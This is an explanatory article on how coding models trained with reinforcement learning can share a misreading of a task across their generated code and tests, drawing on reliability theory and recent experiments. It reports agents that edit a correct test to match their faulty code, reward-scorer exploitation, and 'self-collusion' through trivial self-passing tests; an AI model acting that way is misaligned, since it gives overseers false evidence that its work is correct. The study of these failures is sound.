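# Restoring independence between generated code and generated tests during training

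## How can generated code and its generated tests share a misreading?

Reinforcement learning on code trains a language model to write programs by trial and error. The model receives a task in plain English and writes a program, which a computer runs against tests. Each test pairs an input with an expected output. For example, a test for a function that sorts lists might pair the input [2, 1] with the expected output [1, 2]. Programs that pass earn a reward, and training adjusts the model to produce more programs like them. This method has become a standard stage in building coding models because running a program takes little compute and the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But the result does depend on the expected outputs, which are now often written by a language model, frequently the same one that writes the programs. If that model has misunderstood the task, its programs and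 tests can agree with each other and both be wrong.

### Training on tests

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the basic loop. For each question, the model in training produced 16 answers. Where the question was a competition programming problem, predefined test cases decided whether an answer earned its reward. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, then compared each answer with the others in its group. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

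advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Training makes the model more likely to repeat an answer with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat one with a negative advantage. Each update used 512 answers to 32 questions, and the first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps.

The formula includes the reward but not the task itself, so any code that passes the tests counts as correct. Guo and colleagues did not use a neural network to score reasoning tasks, because they had seen models learn to exploit such scorers in large-scale training. Running tests avoids that weakness only to the extent that the expected outputs are correct.

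Reliable expected outputs are scarce. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) says that tests written by human experts are the most accurate but cost too much for anything larger than a small benchmark. Even well-known contest problems can lack usable tests. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports collecting 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. Their original test cases were not public, so an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generated candidate tests. The DeepSeek team then used known correct submissions to discard tests with wrong outputs, and known incorrect submissions to select tests that could detect mistakes. Filtering against these submissions made the remaining tests ground-truth tests, meaning tests whose expected outputs come from a trusted source outside the model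 in training.

Most tasks have no such archive. In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B invent programming problems from snippets of open-source code, and kept 103,280 after removing duplicates. These problems had no trusted solutions, so the expected outputs had to come from a model too.

### Coder, tester and passing matrix

A single model can write both the programs and the tests, acting as the coder under one prompt and the tester under another. This arrangement is common. *Code-A1* (2026), a paper on training code and test models against each other, cites four frameworks from 2025 that use it.

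*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a coder and a tester without any outside answers. The coder samples several programs for a task, and the tester samples several tests. The system runs every program against every test and records the results in a passing matrix, with one row per program, one column per test, and a 1 for each pass or 0 for each failure. A selection rule then picks a set of programs that the tests jointly support. The simplest rule takes the programs with the most passes. Selected programs earn a reward of 1 and the others 0. A test earns its main reward if a program drawn from the selected set passes it, with a bonus for rejecting deliberately broken copies of that program. This is a consensus reward because programs and tests earn it by agreeing with each other.

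Lin and colleagues applied the same idea through repeated rounds of fine-tuning and preference training. If at least one program passed all the generated tests for a problem, they assumed the program and the tests were both correct and trained the model on both. They used programs that failed those tests as examples to avoid. Three rounds raised the model's pass rate from 18.2% to 27.2% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, and from 38.6% to 41.0% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

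When a program and a test agree, that is some evidence that both are right, because they seldom contain the same random error. But a benchmark average cannot show what happened on the tasks where the model's error was systematic.

### The "at most n" example

A model might be asked to write a program for the task "count the values in the list that are at most n". For the list [3, 5, 5, 8] and n = 5, the right answer is 3, because 3, 5 and 5 qualify. If the model reads "at most" as "less than", its program counts only the 3 and returns 1. When it writes a test under the same misreading, the expected output is also 1. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) planted this misreading in a small model for a training experiment in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*

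The misreading need not appear in every sample. Say the coder writes eight programs and the tester writes eight tests, all on this input, and six of each rest on the wrong reading. The passing matrix then has four blocks:

| | 6 tests with expected output 1 | 2 tests with expected output 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 programs that return 1 (wrong) | pass | fail |
| 2 programs that return 3 (right) | fail | pass |

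Each wrong program passes six tests and each correct program passes two. The selection rule picks the six wrong programs, which get a reward of 1, while the two correct ones get 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each wrong program has an advantage of +0.58 and each correct program has one of −1.73. The update therefore makes the wrong reading, "less than", more likely and the correct reading, "at most", less likely.

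Likewise, tests with expected output 1 agree with the selected programs and earn the reward, while those with expected output 3 do not. Since the same model writes the code and the tests, both updates push it toward the same error. Ground-truth tests would have reversed the signs, giving +1.73 to each right program and −0.58 to each wrong one.

Suppose that in the next round seven of the eight programs and seven of the eight tests carry the misreading. The one correct program then has an advantage of −2.65. Once all eight programs share the misreading, every reward equals the mean, the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing more from the task. An engineer tracking the share of passes in the matrix would see it rise from 63% to 78% to 100%, while the share of correct programs falls from 25% to zero.

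Would more tests help? Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, derive a condition that settles the matter. (Their own system still rewards the coder on ground-truth tests, so it is not a pure case of consensus training.) Let p be the probability that a generated test is correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. Correct programs pass every correct test and fail every wrong one. The average lead of a correct program over a wrong one, per test, is then

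μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If μ is positive and there are enough tests, the correct program will almost certainly pass more of them than a wrong program. Usually b is small, because a wrong test expects an arbitrary output that a wrong program is unlikely to return. Wang and colleagues rely on this, but warn that counting passes can be unreliable when tests are inaccurate, the problem is ambiguous, or only two outputs are possible.

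A shared misreading raises b to 1. In the example, a is 0 and b is 1, so μ = 2p − 1, which is −0.5 when a quarter of the tests are correct. More tests from the same tester make the wrong program more certain to win. For a task like this one, consensus training can remove a misreading that appears in a minority of the model's tests, but it entrenches one that appears in a majority.

Voting on the expected output makes such a case worse. Lin and colleagues had their model produce several expected outputs for each input and kept the most common one. This works against random errors, and on MBPP it raised the test pass rate against known-good solutions from 18.6% to 24.8%. But in the example, six votes for 1 beat two votes for 3, so the correct output is discarded before any program runs. Their method then uses the rejected outputs as examples for the tester to avoid, so the tester would learn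 that 3 is a mistake.

### Three faults that look alike

A wrong program can come out of this kind of training for several reasons, and only some of them call for independent tests.

One kind of error is a slip in the code. The model understands "at most" but writes a loop that skips the first value, so the program returns 2. A test with expected output 3 catches the error. The same model can write that test because it understood the task correctly.

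A test can also be weak, meaning that it is correct but checks too little. On the list [3, 4, 8] with n = 5, "at most" and "less than" both give 2, so a program with the wrong comparison passes an accurate test. Better-chosen inputs help, and Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit inside a training loop. They trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 contest problems, using tests written to break nearly correct programs and then selected for variety. The model scored 67.8 on LiveCodeBench, against 65.4 with the original tests, before any change to the reward rule. The expected outputs came from running reference solutions, so these tests could not contain a misreading from the model in training, and the gain is evidence only about coverage.

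Choosing better inputs does not help when the code and its tests share a misreading. The list [3, 5, 5, 8] is already a distinguishing input, meaning that the two interpretations give different outputs for it, but the wrong program still passes because the expected output is wrong in the same way. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compare this to what reliability engineers call a common-mode failure, where two supposedly separate safeguards fail together because of the same cause. They also distinguish it from the better-known problem of models gaming their tests. A shared misreading can occur without any pressure to score well, even when the model is doing its best at the task as it understands it.

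Independence here means only that the tester has a source of expected outputs that does not carry the coder's misreading, and the tester lacks such a source. If only the coder misreads the task, the program fails the test, as it should. If only the tester misreads it, a correct program fails, which is a false alarm. Both outcomes have drawbacks, and Lin and colleagues point out that when code and test disagree, it is often unclear which is wrong. But the disagreement is at least visible in the passing matrix.

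### How often it happens in practice

The best count so far comes from engineering software, not a training run. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave six models 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a family of methods for computing how structures deform by dividing them into small pieces. Each model tried each task five times in each of two agent set-ups that let it run its code, write its own checks and revise. Of 1,020 trials, 926 ended with a submission, and 249 of those submissions failed an independent evaluation.

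To learn how the agents had come to trust wrong code, the authors then had three language models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) each read the full record of every failed trial alongside the reference solution and label the faults in the agent's checking. A fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, decided the 145 of 249 cases where their labels differed. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculations shared an unvalidated assumption or an error.

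| Model | Failed submissions | With a shared assumption or error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 7 | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 7 | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68 | 11 | 16.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 37 | 16 | 43.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40 | 13 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59 | 17 | 28.8% |

In one trial, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation in its program and in its expected results. The program passed its own tests but failed four of the five independent checks. The task descriptions were long and precise, down to the ordering of arrays, so vague wording alone does not explain such errors. These counts also give no sign that stronger models are immune. Claude Opus 5 had the fewest failures, but more than a third of them were of this kind, though that share is very rough because there were only 19 cases.

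Weak tests were much more common. Hamdi and colleagues found inadequate coverage in 73.1% of the failures and reliance on generic checks, such as whether a matrix was symmetric, in 70.3%. In 4.4%, the pass criteria were too loose to catch a meaningful error. A submission could carry several labels, so some of the 71 also had weak tests. In 12.0% of the failures, the agent changed a test or reinterpreted its result to fit the program. For example, Kimi K3 had a test with the correct expected stress, which disagreed with its code, and replaced that value with a calculation that matched the code's wrong output.

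The 28.5% is a share of failures, and these cases make up about 8% of all 926 submissions. They include wrong formulas used in both the code and its tests, as well as misread instructions. The exact number is uncertain because so many verdicts were split. No model was being trained on these checks, but if they had been used as the reward in a training loop, the Kimi K3 program with the misread parameter would have earned the full reward.

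To address shared misreadings, researchers and developers can hide the code from the tester, vary the prompts, or have a different model write the tests. They can use property-based tests, which check that a stated rule holds on many generated inputs, or metamorphic tests, which check how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. They can have the model list a task's possible interpretations before it writes anything. They can also obtain an anchor, a small set of ground-truth tests or solved tasks, to check and correct the rewards that generated tests produce.

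## How is independence measured, and what does losing it cost?

Engineers who build safety systems faced this problem decades before language models. To guard against faults in a program, they had separate teams write versions of it and compared the outputs. This method, called N-version programming, works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. The same mathematics of joint failure describes a coder and a tester if "fails on the input" is replaced with "misreads the task".

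### Independence, correlation and false agreement

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. For a coder and a tester, this means the tester is no more likely to misread a task when the coder has misread it.

Suppose the coder misreads 30 tasks out of 100 and the tester also misreads 30. If their errors are independent, about 9 tasks (30% of 30) should appear on both lists. The correlation of the two records, φ (phi), measures how far the real overlap departs from that figure. Writing c for the coder's misreading rate and t for the tester's,

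φ = (P(both misread) − ct) / √(c(1 − c) × t(1 − t))

An overlap of 9 tasks gives φ = 0, an overlap of 20 gives 0.52, and an overlap of all 30 gives 1. A negative φ means that the two tend to err on different tasks. The numerator of φ is the covariance of the two records. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) uses this covariance to split the joint failures of two known programs into the part expected under independence and the excess.

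The false agreement rate affects training more directly. It is the share of programs written from a misreading of the task that the generated check accepts. If there are only two readings and every test uses an input that distinguishes them, a wrong program passes exactly when the tester shares the coder's misreading. If the tester also misreads 20 of the 30 tasks that the coder misreads, the rate is 67%, compared with 30% under independence. Weak tests raise the false agreement rate without changing φ, because they accept the wrong program whichever reading the tester used.

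Independence is not the same as accuracy. A tester that flips a coin to choose between the two possible outputs makes errors that have nothing to do with the coder's, so φ is zero. But it passes half the correct programs and half the wrong ones, so a pass is worthless. In general, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by

share of correct programs that pass / share of wrong programs that pass

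For the coin-flipper this ratio is 1. A useful tester needs a ratio well above 1, which requires both reasonable accuracy and errors that don't follow the coder's.

### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

It seems natural that two authors who never communicate would err independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that they generally don't. In their model, each input has its own probability of defeating an author picked at random. Applied to misreadings, let θ be the probability that an author misreads a particular task. Two authors who work separately both misread that task with probability θ². Averaging over all tasks gives

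P(both misread) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence predicts a shared error rate equal to the squared average. The variance added to it can't be negative, so the actual rate is at least that high, and it is higher unless every task is equally easy to misread. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25. Littlewood and colleagues explain that when one author fails, the task is probably hard, so the other author is more likely to fail too.

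Sampling programs and tests separately therefore gives no protection when one model writes both, because the equation already assumes separate sampling and the variance remains.

The effect of losing independence is easy to calculate in a simple case where each task has two possible readings and the coder and tester each misread 30% of tasks on average. They have the same θ on any given task but sample separately. Every test distinguishes the two readings, and neither the coder nor the tester makes other errors. Before testing, a program is correct with probability 0.70.

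| How misreadings fall across tasks | Variance of θ | Both misread | φ | False agreement rate | Chance the code is correct after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance on every task | 0 | 9% | 0 | 30% | 0.845 |
| 60% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 0.09 | 18% | 0.43 | 60% | 0.763 |
| Certain on 30% of tasks, none on the rest | 0.21 | 30% | 1 | 100% | 0.70 |

If the coder and tester each misread 30% of tasks and the misreadings are spread evenly, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. A program therefore passes 58% of the time, and about 84.5% of passing programs are correct (0.49/0.58). If the misreadings always fall on the same 30% of tasks, every program passes and 70% of them are correct, the same share as without the test.

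False alarms move in the opposite direction. The tester fails 30% of correct programs in the evenly spread case, 17% in the middle row and none in the last. An engineer who judged the tester by its false alarms would therefore rate the useless one in the last row best.

The gap is much larger when errors are rare. Littlewood and colleagues give a made-up example in which a typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs, but in the example they fail together on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as often.

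### When the two authors differ in kind

Eckhardt and Lee drew both authors from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to authors who work by different methods, such as teams that must use different programming languages. Each kind of author now has its own probability of misreading each task, θ₁ and θ₂, and the variance becomes a covariance:

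P(both misread) = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance between the coder's and tester's misreadings can be negative. Suppose the coder misreads 60% of the time on one half of the tasks and never on the other half, while the tester does the reverse. Each misreads 30% of tasks overall, but they never misread the same task. Every program that passes is therefore correct, but only 40% of programs pass.

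Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation between two methods in data from a real programming experiment, and a negative one in data from a study with deliberately planted errors, which they call rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. A positive covariance can still be an improvement if it is smaller than the variance it replaces.

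They also warn that a very different method may be less reliable, which can cancel the benefit. Similarly, replacing a tester with a more independent but less accurate one can make the reward worse. Suppose a tester's errors are completely independent of the coder's, but it misreads 45% of tasks. A pass then raises the chance of correct code from 0.70 to only 0.74, while a pass from the correlated tester in the middle row of the table, which misreads 30%, raises it to 0.763.

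### How much more tests add

A training system can generate tests cheaply, so it is tempting to make up for correlated errors with numbers. Suppose n tests each give a verdict on which reading is right, every verdict has variance σ², and every pair of verdicts has correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of m independent tests would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent tests the n correlated ones are worth:

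m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.5, 16 tests are worth 16/8.5, or about 1.9, independent tests. A thousand tests are worth just under 2, because m cannot exceed 1/r. If the tests are separate samples from one tester, Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that r is the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average misreading rate. In the middle row of the table, r is 0.43, so no number of tests is worth more than about 2.3 independent ones.

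The formula assumes that all tests are equally reliable and that every pair is equally correlated. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could describe joint failures, because the chance of identical wrong outputs varies from input to input. The formula also describes only how much the average verdict fluctuates, not whether it settles on the right answer.

A majority vote among tests can settle on the wrong answer. Suppose that, in the middle row, a program is accepted if it agrees with most of the tests. With one test, an accepted program is correct with probability 0.763. With three tests this drops to 0.746, and with very many it approaches 0.625, which is worse than not testing at all. The drop comes from the half of the tasks where most tests contain the misreading, as in the "at most n" example. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern for programs that vote. In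 one of their examples, reliability peaked at seven versions and fell when more were added.

Requiring a program to pass every test avoids the wrong majority, because tests based on different readings contradict each other and no program can satisfy them all. But the half of the tasks where misreadings occur then produce no reward, so the model learns nothing from them. And if the misreading is certain, as in the last row of the table, the tests all agree and the wrong program passes them.

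### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence used human programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at universities in Virginia (9) and California (18) each write a Pascal program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, which the researchers had rewritten to remove ambiguities found in an earlier project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a shared set might have filtered out the same faults from every program.

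Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. For each input, a program produced 241 true-or-false results, and any wrong result counted as a failure on that input. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs.

But when programs failed, they often failed together. Two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 cases that independence predicts from their individual failure rates. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program and one California program failed together 325 times, so the overlap did not come only from classmates who shared a teacher.

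About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lay on a line and forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson judged that none of the common faults came from an unclear specification. Their result is evidence that people share misconceptions about a clearly stated problem, but it doesn't measure how often they would misread a vague one in the same way.

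Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study of six programs, where only one pair among 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. Around 1990, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They objected that counting identical faults does not measure independence, because in their experiment faults that looked unrelated had often made programs fail on the same inputs. They could find no sign that the rival study had tested for independence. They also noted that a NASA-led group that included one of the critics had collected the same type of data from 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion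 as they had.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, though they claimed only that independence failed for this one program. They never said that extra versions were useless, and the average failure rate did fall from about 700 in a million for single programs to about 40 in a million for groups of three that voted. If the failures had been independent, it would have fallen to about 1 in a million, based on the rates in their original table. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found more joint failures than independence would predict, 429 against an expected 115.

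Knight and Leveson also argue in their reply that if programmers tend to make certain errors, the people who write test data probably make them too. As support, they cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused the joint failures.

### When a learner can average out wrong labels

In both kinds of experiment, the programs were finished before anyone compared them. Training adds the question of what a model learns from labels that are sometimes wrong. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) identified a condition under which these errors do little harm. In co-training, two classifiers use different parts, or "views", of the same example, and each labels new examples for the other to learn from. The paper's classifiers identified the home pages of university courses, one from the words on the page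 and the other from the words in links pointing to it.

The condition is that, once the true label is known, one view gives no further information about the other. If it holds, the link classifier's mistakes fall at random on the pages the page classifier learns from. Let α be the chance that the link classifier mislabels a true course page and β the chance that it mislabels any other page. Blum and Mitchell proved that a learner that can cope with random label noise can still learn the right rule from these labels as long as α + β is less than 1. Labeling pages by coin flip gives α = β = 0.5, which fails this requirement even though the errors are independent.

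For a coder and a tester, the condition would mean that the tester's misreadings are unrelated to anything the coder can see in the task. If the tester misreads a random 30% of "at most" tasks, the correct reading is still rewarded more often than the wrong one, so the coder can learn it. If the tester misreads all of them, its errors depend on the wording, and the coder learns the misreading as a rule. Both roles normally read the same task description, so they share one view of the task instead of having two.

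Blum and Mitchell tested co-training inside a training loop, but with naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple models based on word counts. Starting from 12 labelled pages and a pool of unlabelled ones, co-training cut the combined classifier's error rate from 11.1% to 5.0%. The link classifier improved much less, from 12.4% to 11.6%. They thought the independence condition somewhat plausible for web pages, because one person writes a page and others write the links to it. But they added that their theorem makes the condition look less plausible, because the condition would allow almost everything to be learned from unlabelled data.

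### CodeT's assumption

The same issue arises in a widely used method for choosing among generated programs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, sampled programs and tests from one model, grouped the programs that passed exactly the same tests, and gave each group a score:

score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

CodeT returns a program from the highest-scoring group. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, it raised the share of problems solved on the first try from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and from 0.7% to 2.1% on the much harder CodeContests. The gains came from selecting among finished programs, and no model was trained on the selections. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) still uses the rule to discard invalid generated tests.

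Chen and colleagues assume that the model samples programs and tests independently for a given problem, and that wrong programs are diverse and seldom agree by chance. The first assumption is true by construction, but as Eckhardt and Lee's equation shows, it doesn't make errors independent across problems. The method depends mainly on the second, which is reasonable for slips in the code, since there are many ways to make one. But programs that share a misreading of the problem agree every time. In the earlier "at most n" example, the wrong group scores 6 × 6 = 36 and the correct group scores 2 × 2 = 4.

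When CodeT picks the wrong group, the user gets one bad answer. A wrong pick does more harm when the same rule sets the reward, as in one version of Fan and colleagues' training loop, because each choice changes the model and so affects later choices. They found that fixed selection rules become less trustworthy during training as the reliability of the coder and tester shifts. They attribute this to each rule's built-in assumption, such as that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, which may stop being true.

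The two-reading model suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a language model misreads 80% of tasks with probability 0.2 and the other 20% with probability 0.7. Its average misreading rate is 30%, φ is only 0.19, and a pass raises the chance that the code is correct from 0.70 to 0.80. If consensus training strengthens whichever reading has the majority, it will eventually eliminate misreading on the first set of tasks and make it certain on the second. The share of correct programs then rises from 70% to 80%, which looks like success on a benchmark, but φ also rises to 1, and a pass no longer gives any evidence that the code is correct.

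## Does it help to hide the code from the tester or to vary the prompt?

The easiest remedies still use one model as both coder and tester but separate the two roles. A developer can hide the program from the tester, sample more tests with more randomness, or reword the task before the tester reads it. How much each helps depends on how the coder's mistake got into the tests.

### Copied faults and shared readings

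In the "at most n" example, the faulty program returns 1 instead of 3. If the tester's prompt includes that program, the tester may work out the expected output by following the code and also write 1, which is a copied fault. In a shared misreading, the tester arrives at 1 without seeing any program.

Language models copy easily because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything in the prompt influences the next one. Hiding the program removes its influence, but the task statement stays in the prompt and the model reads it the same way.

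Suppose that, when the coder has misread a task, the tester would make the same misreading on its own with probability s. When it would have read the task correctly, it copies the program's behaviour with probability k if it can see the code. If every test uses a distinguishing input, the false agreement rate is

- code visible: s + (1 − s)k
- code hidden: s

With s = 0.6 and k = 0.5, hiding the code lowers the rate from 80% to 60%. If s is close to 1, hiding the code barely lowers the rate, even for a tester that always copies.

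### What hiding the code achieves

The most direct measurement comes from one-off testing of finished programs, not from a training loop. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) used five models: Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. Its tasks came from MBPP, HumanEval+ (HumanEval with many more reference tests) and BigCodeBench (1,140 more realistic tasks that draw on 139 Python libraries).

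They wanted programs that were wrong but not obviously wrong. For each task they sampled ten programs per model and kept those that ran without crashing but gave a wrong output on at least one reference test. They dropped programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, and if several were left for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest. The models then wrote tests for these programs. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

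In the main comparison, the model either wrote tests in a fresh session from the task description alone, or continued a conversation in which the faulty program appeared as its own first reply, to imitate an ordinary session with a coding agent. Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. The detection rate fell for all five models, by between 7.9 percentage points (Llama 3.3) and 17.7 (GPT-4.1-mini). GPT-5-mini, which used its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which didn't, both lost about 14 points.

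Adding the program to the prompt alongside the description had a similar effect, lowering detection by 13.2 points on average. Removing the description then lowered detection by another 1.9 points, and this further drop was not statistically significant for any model. The models apparently made little use of the description when the program was in the prompt.

More elaborate prompts recovered none of the fault detection lost by showing the models the program. Konstantinou and colleagues had the models summarise the code before testing it, reason step by step (chain-of-thought), or check their draft tests against a series of questions (chain-of-verification). When the models could see the program, fault detection with each technique averaged about 13 to 16 points lower than with a plain prompt containing only the description.

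The number of tests doesn't explain the gap. With chain-of-verification, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set found fewer faults. Tests written with and without the code in view also ran almost the same share of the program's lines. Tests from the description detected the most faults, even though they were often the least likely to use an input on which the faulty program misbehaved. This suggests that the difference lies in the expected outputs, although those were not checked directly.

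Even with the code hidden, the tests missed about three quarters of the faults. Some tests probably never used an input that exposed the fault. Others used such an input but expected the wrong output, because the tester either misread the task or miscalculated. The study doesn't separate these cases, so it can't show how many misses came from shared misreadings. It also discarded programs that failed most of the reference tests, which would exclude most programs that misunderstood the main point of a task.

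### The 2024 study of incorrect code

Earlier work shows what a developer gives up by hiding code that happens to be correct. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, gave 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, 470 tasks from three benchmarks. This too was one-off testing. Averaged over the benchmarks, the share of correct tests was:

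| What the tester saw | Correct tests |
|---|---|
| Description and correct program | 73.9% |
| Description only | 72.4% |
| Description and incorrect program | 47.1% |

Hiding the program from the tester lowered the accuracy of expected outputs by 1.5 points when the program was right and raised it by about 25 points when the program was wrong. During training, it isn't known in advance which programs are right, so hiding all of them is probably better for accuracy.

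The gain in catching bad programs was much smaller. Tests written from the description alone exposed 69% of the incorrect programs, compared with 63% when the tester had also seen the program. Huang and colleagues picked an incorrect program at random for each task instead of the hardest one, and a single good test is enough to expose an easy fault. Among the incorrect tests that GPT-4 wrote for HumanEval from the description alone, 99.3% had a wrong expected output and 0.7% had a bad input. Those wrong outputs would include both shared misreadings and simple miscalculations.

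Huang and colleagues also found that replacing a correct program with an incorrect one lowered test accuracy by 17.1 points when the programs came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the model had written them itself. They conclude that models are less easily misled by their own code. The drop may also be smaller because the tester already shares the misreading behind its own faulty program, so seeing that program adds little new error. If so, the result is not reassuring for a system where one model writes both the code and the tests. The averages are also unstable, since the effect for individual models and benchmarks ranged from a 76-point loss to a 52-point gain.

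### Training systems that already hide the code

Several co-training systems already hide the code from the tester. In both Fan and colleagues' system and Wang and colleagues' system, the tester's prompt contains the problem statement and some formatting instructions, but no program. *Code-A1* trains separate code and test models, but its single-model baseline also hides the code, for a different reason. A model that earns rewards in both roles could look at its own program and write trivial tests that the program is sure to pass, which *Code-A1* calls self-collusion.

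These systems therefore already have whatever benefit hiding the code brings, and the shared misreadings described in the earlier sections remain. The coder's behaviour can also affect the tester through the reward. Fan and colleagues reward tests for agreeing with the selected programs, so if those programs reflect a misreading, the tester learns to expect their outputs even though it never sees the code.

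Hiding the code also has a drawback, which *Code-A1* measured in a training loop with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. When the test model could no longer see the program, the code model's score on HumanEval+ fell from 72.69 to 68.66, and its average over three benchmarks fell from 56.95 to 55.00. A tester that sees only the task tends to write generic tests rather than ones aimed at the program's particular weaknesses.

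However, copying could do no harm in that experiment, because the system ran every test input through a known correct solution and replaced any wrong expected output. Without such a solution, a developer could try to keep most of the benefit by splitting the tester's job between two calls. The first would read the program and choose inputs, and a fresh second call would work out the expected outputs from the task description alone. That would block copied faults, but the second call could still misread the task.

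### Resampling and temperature

The usual way to get varied tests from one model is to sample several for the same task. The temperature T controls how much the samples vary. The model gives each possible next token a score z and picks it with probability proportional to exp(z/T), so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

To see what this does to a misreading, suppose that the model's reading depends on a single choice between two tokens. Then

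odds of misreading at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

If the odds are above 1 at one temperature, they are above 1 at every temperature. Raising the temperature can bring a minority reading closer to half of the samples but can't make it the majority. The table compares a model whose tests follow the right reading 40% of the time at T = 1 with one whose tests almost always follow the wrong reading.

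| Temperature | Wavering model: tests with the right reading | At least one in eight | Settled model: tests with the right reading | At least one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 95% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 40% | 98% | 1% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 99% | 4.5% | 31% |

Eight samples from the wavering model will almost always include both readings, so the disagreement shows up in the passing matrix. As before, the more common reading then tends to get the majority. A majority of nine tests is right 73% of the time if 60% of tests follow the right reading, but only 27% of the time if 40% do.

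Resampling does almost nothing for the settled model. At T = 1, all eight tests usually share the misreading. At T = 1.5, a single test is sometimes correct, but a vote would discard it. In practice, a reading rarely depends on one token. A higher temperature also causes false alarms by making errors more likely elsewhere in the test, such as in the arithmetic behind an expected output.

### Rewording the task

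Unlike changing the temperature, rewording the prompt can change which interpretation the model is most likely to use. A model that misinterprets "at most n" might interpret "n or less" correctly.

The best evidence for varied prompts comes from tests written for bug reports. In *Otter*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) used 449 reports from Python projects. They counted a test as correct if it failed on the old code and passed after the developers' fix. With GPT-4o, their main prompt produced a correct test for 31.4% of the reports. When they used five prompts that supplied different background from the project, at least one of the five tests was correct for 44%. They varied the prompt instead of raising the temperature because a higher temperature gave worse and less varied tests in early trials.

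A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025), had the model rewrite the bug report in five ways: putting it into a standard format, simplifying its language, removing code snippets, adding a draft test, and adding a draft fix. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five prompts without the rewrites gave at least one correct test for 57.9% of reports, and adding the five rewrites raised this to 71.7%. Sampling at temperatures of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 did worse for the same number of tests. The gains diminish as prompts are added, though, and dropping any one of the ten prompts lost at most 10 of the 322 reports that the full set covered.

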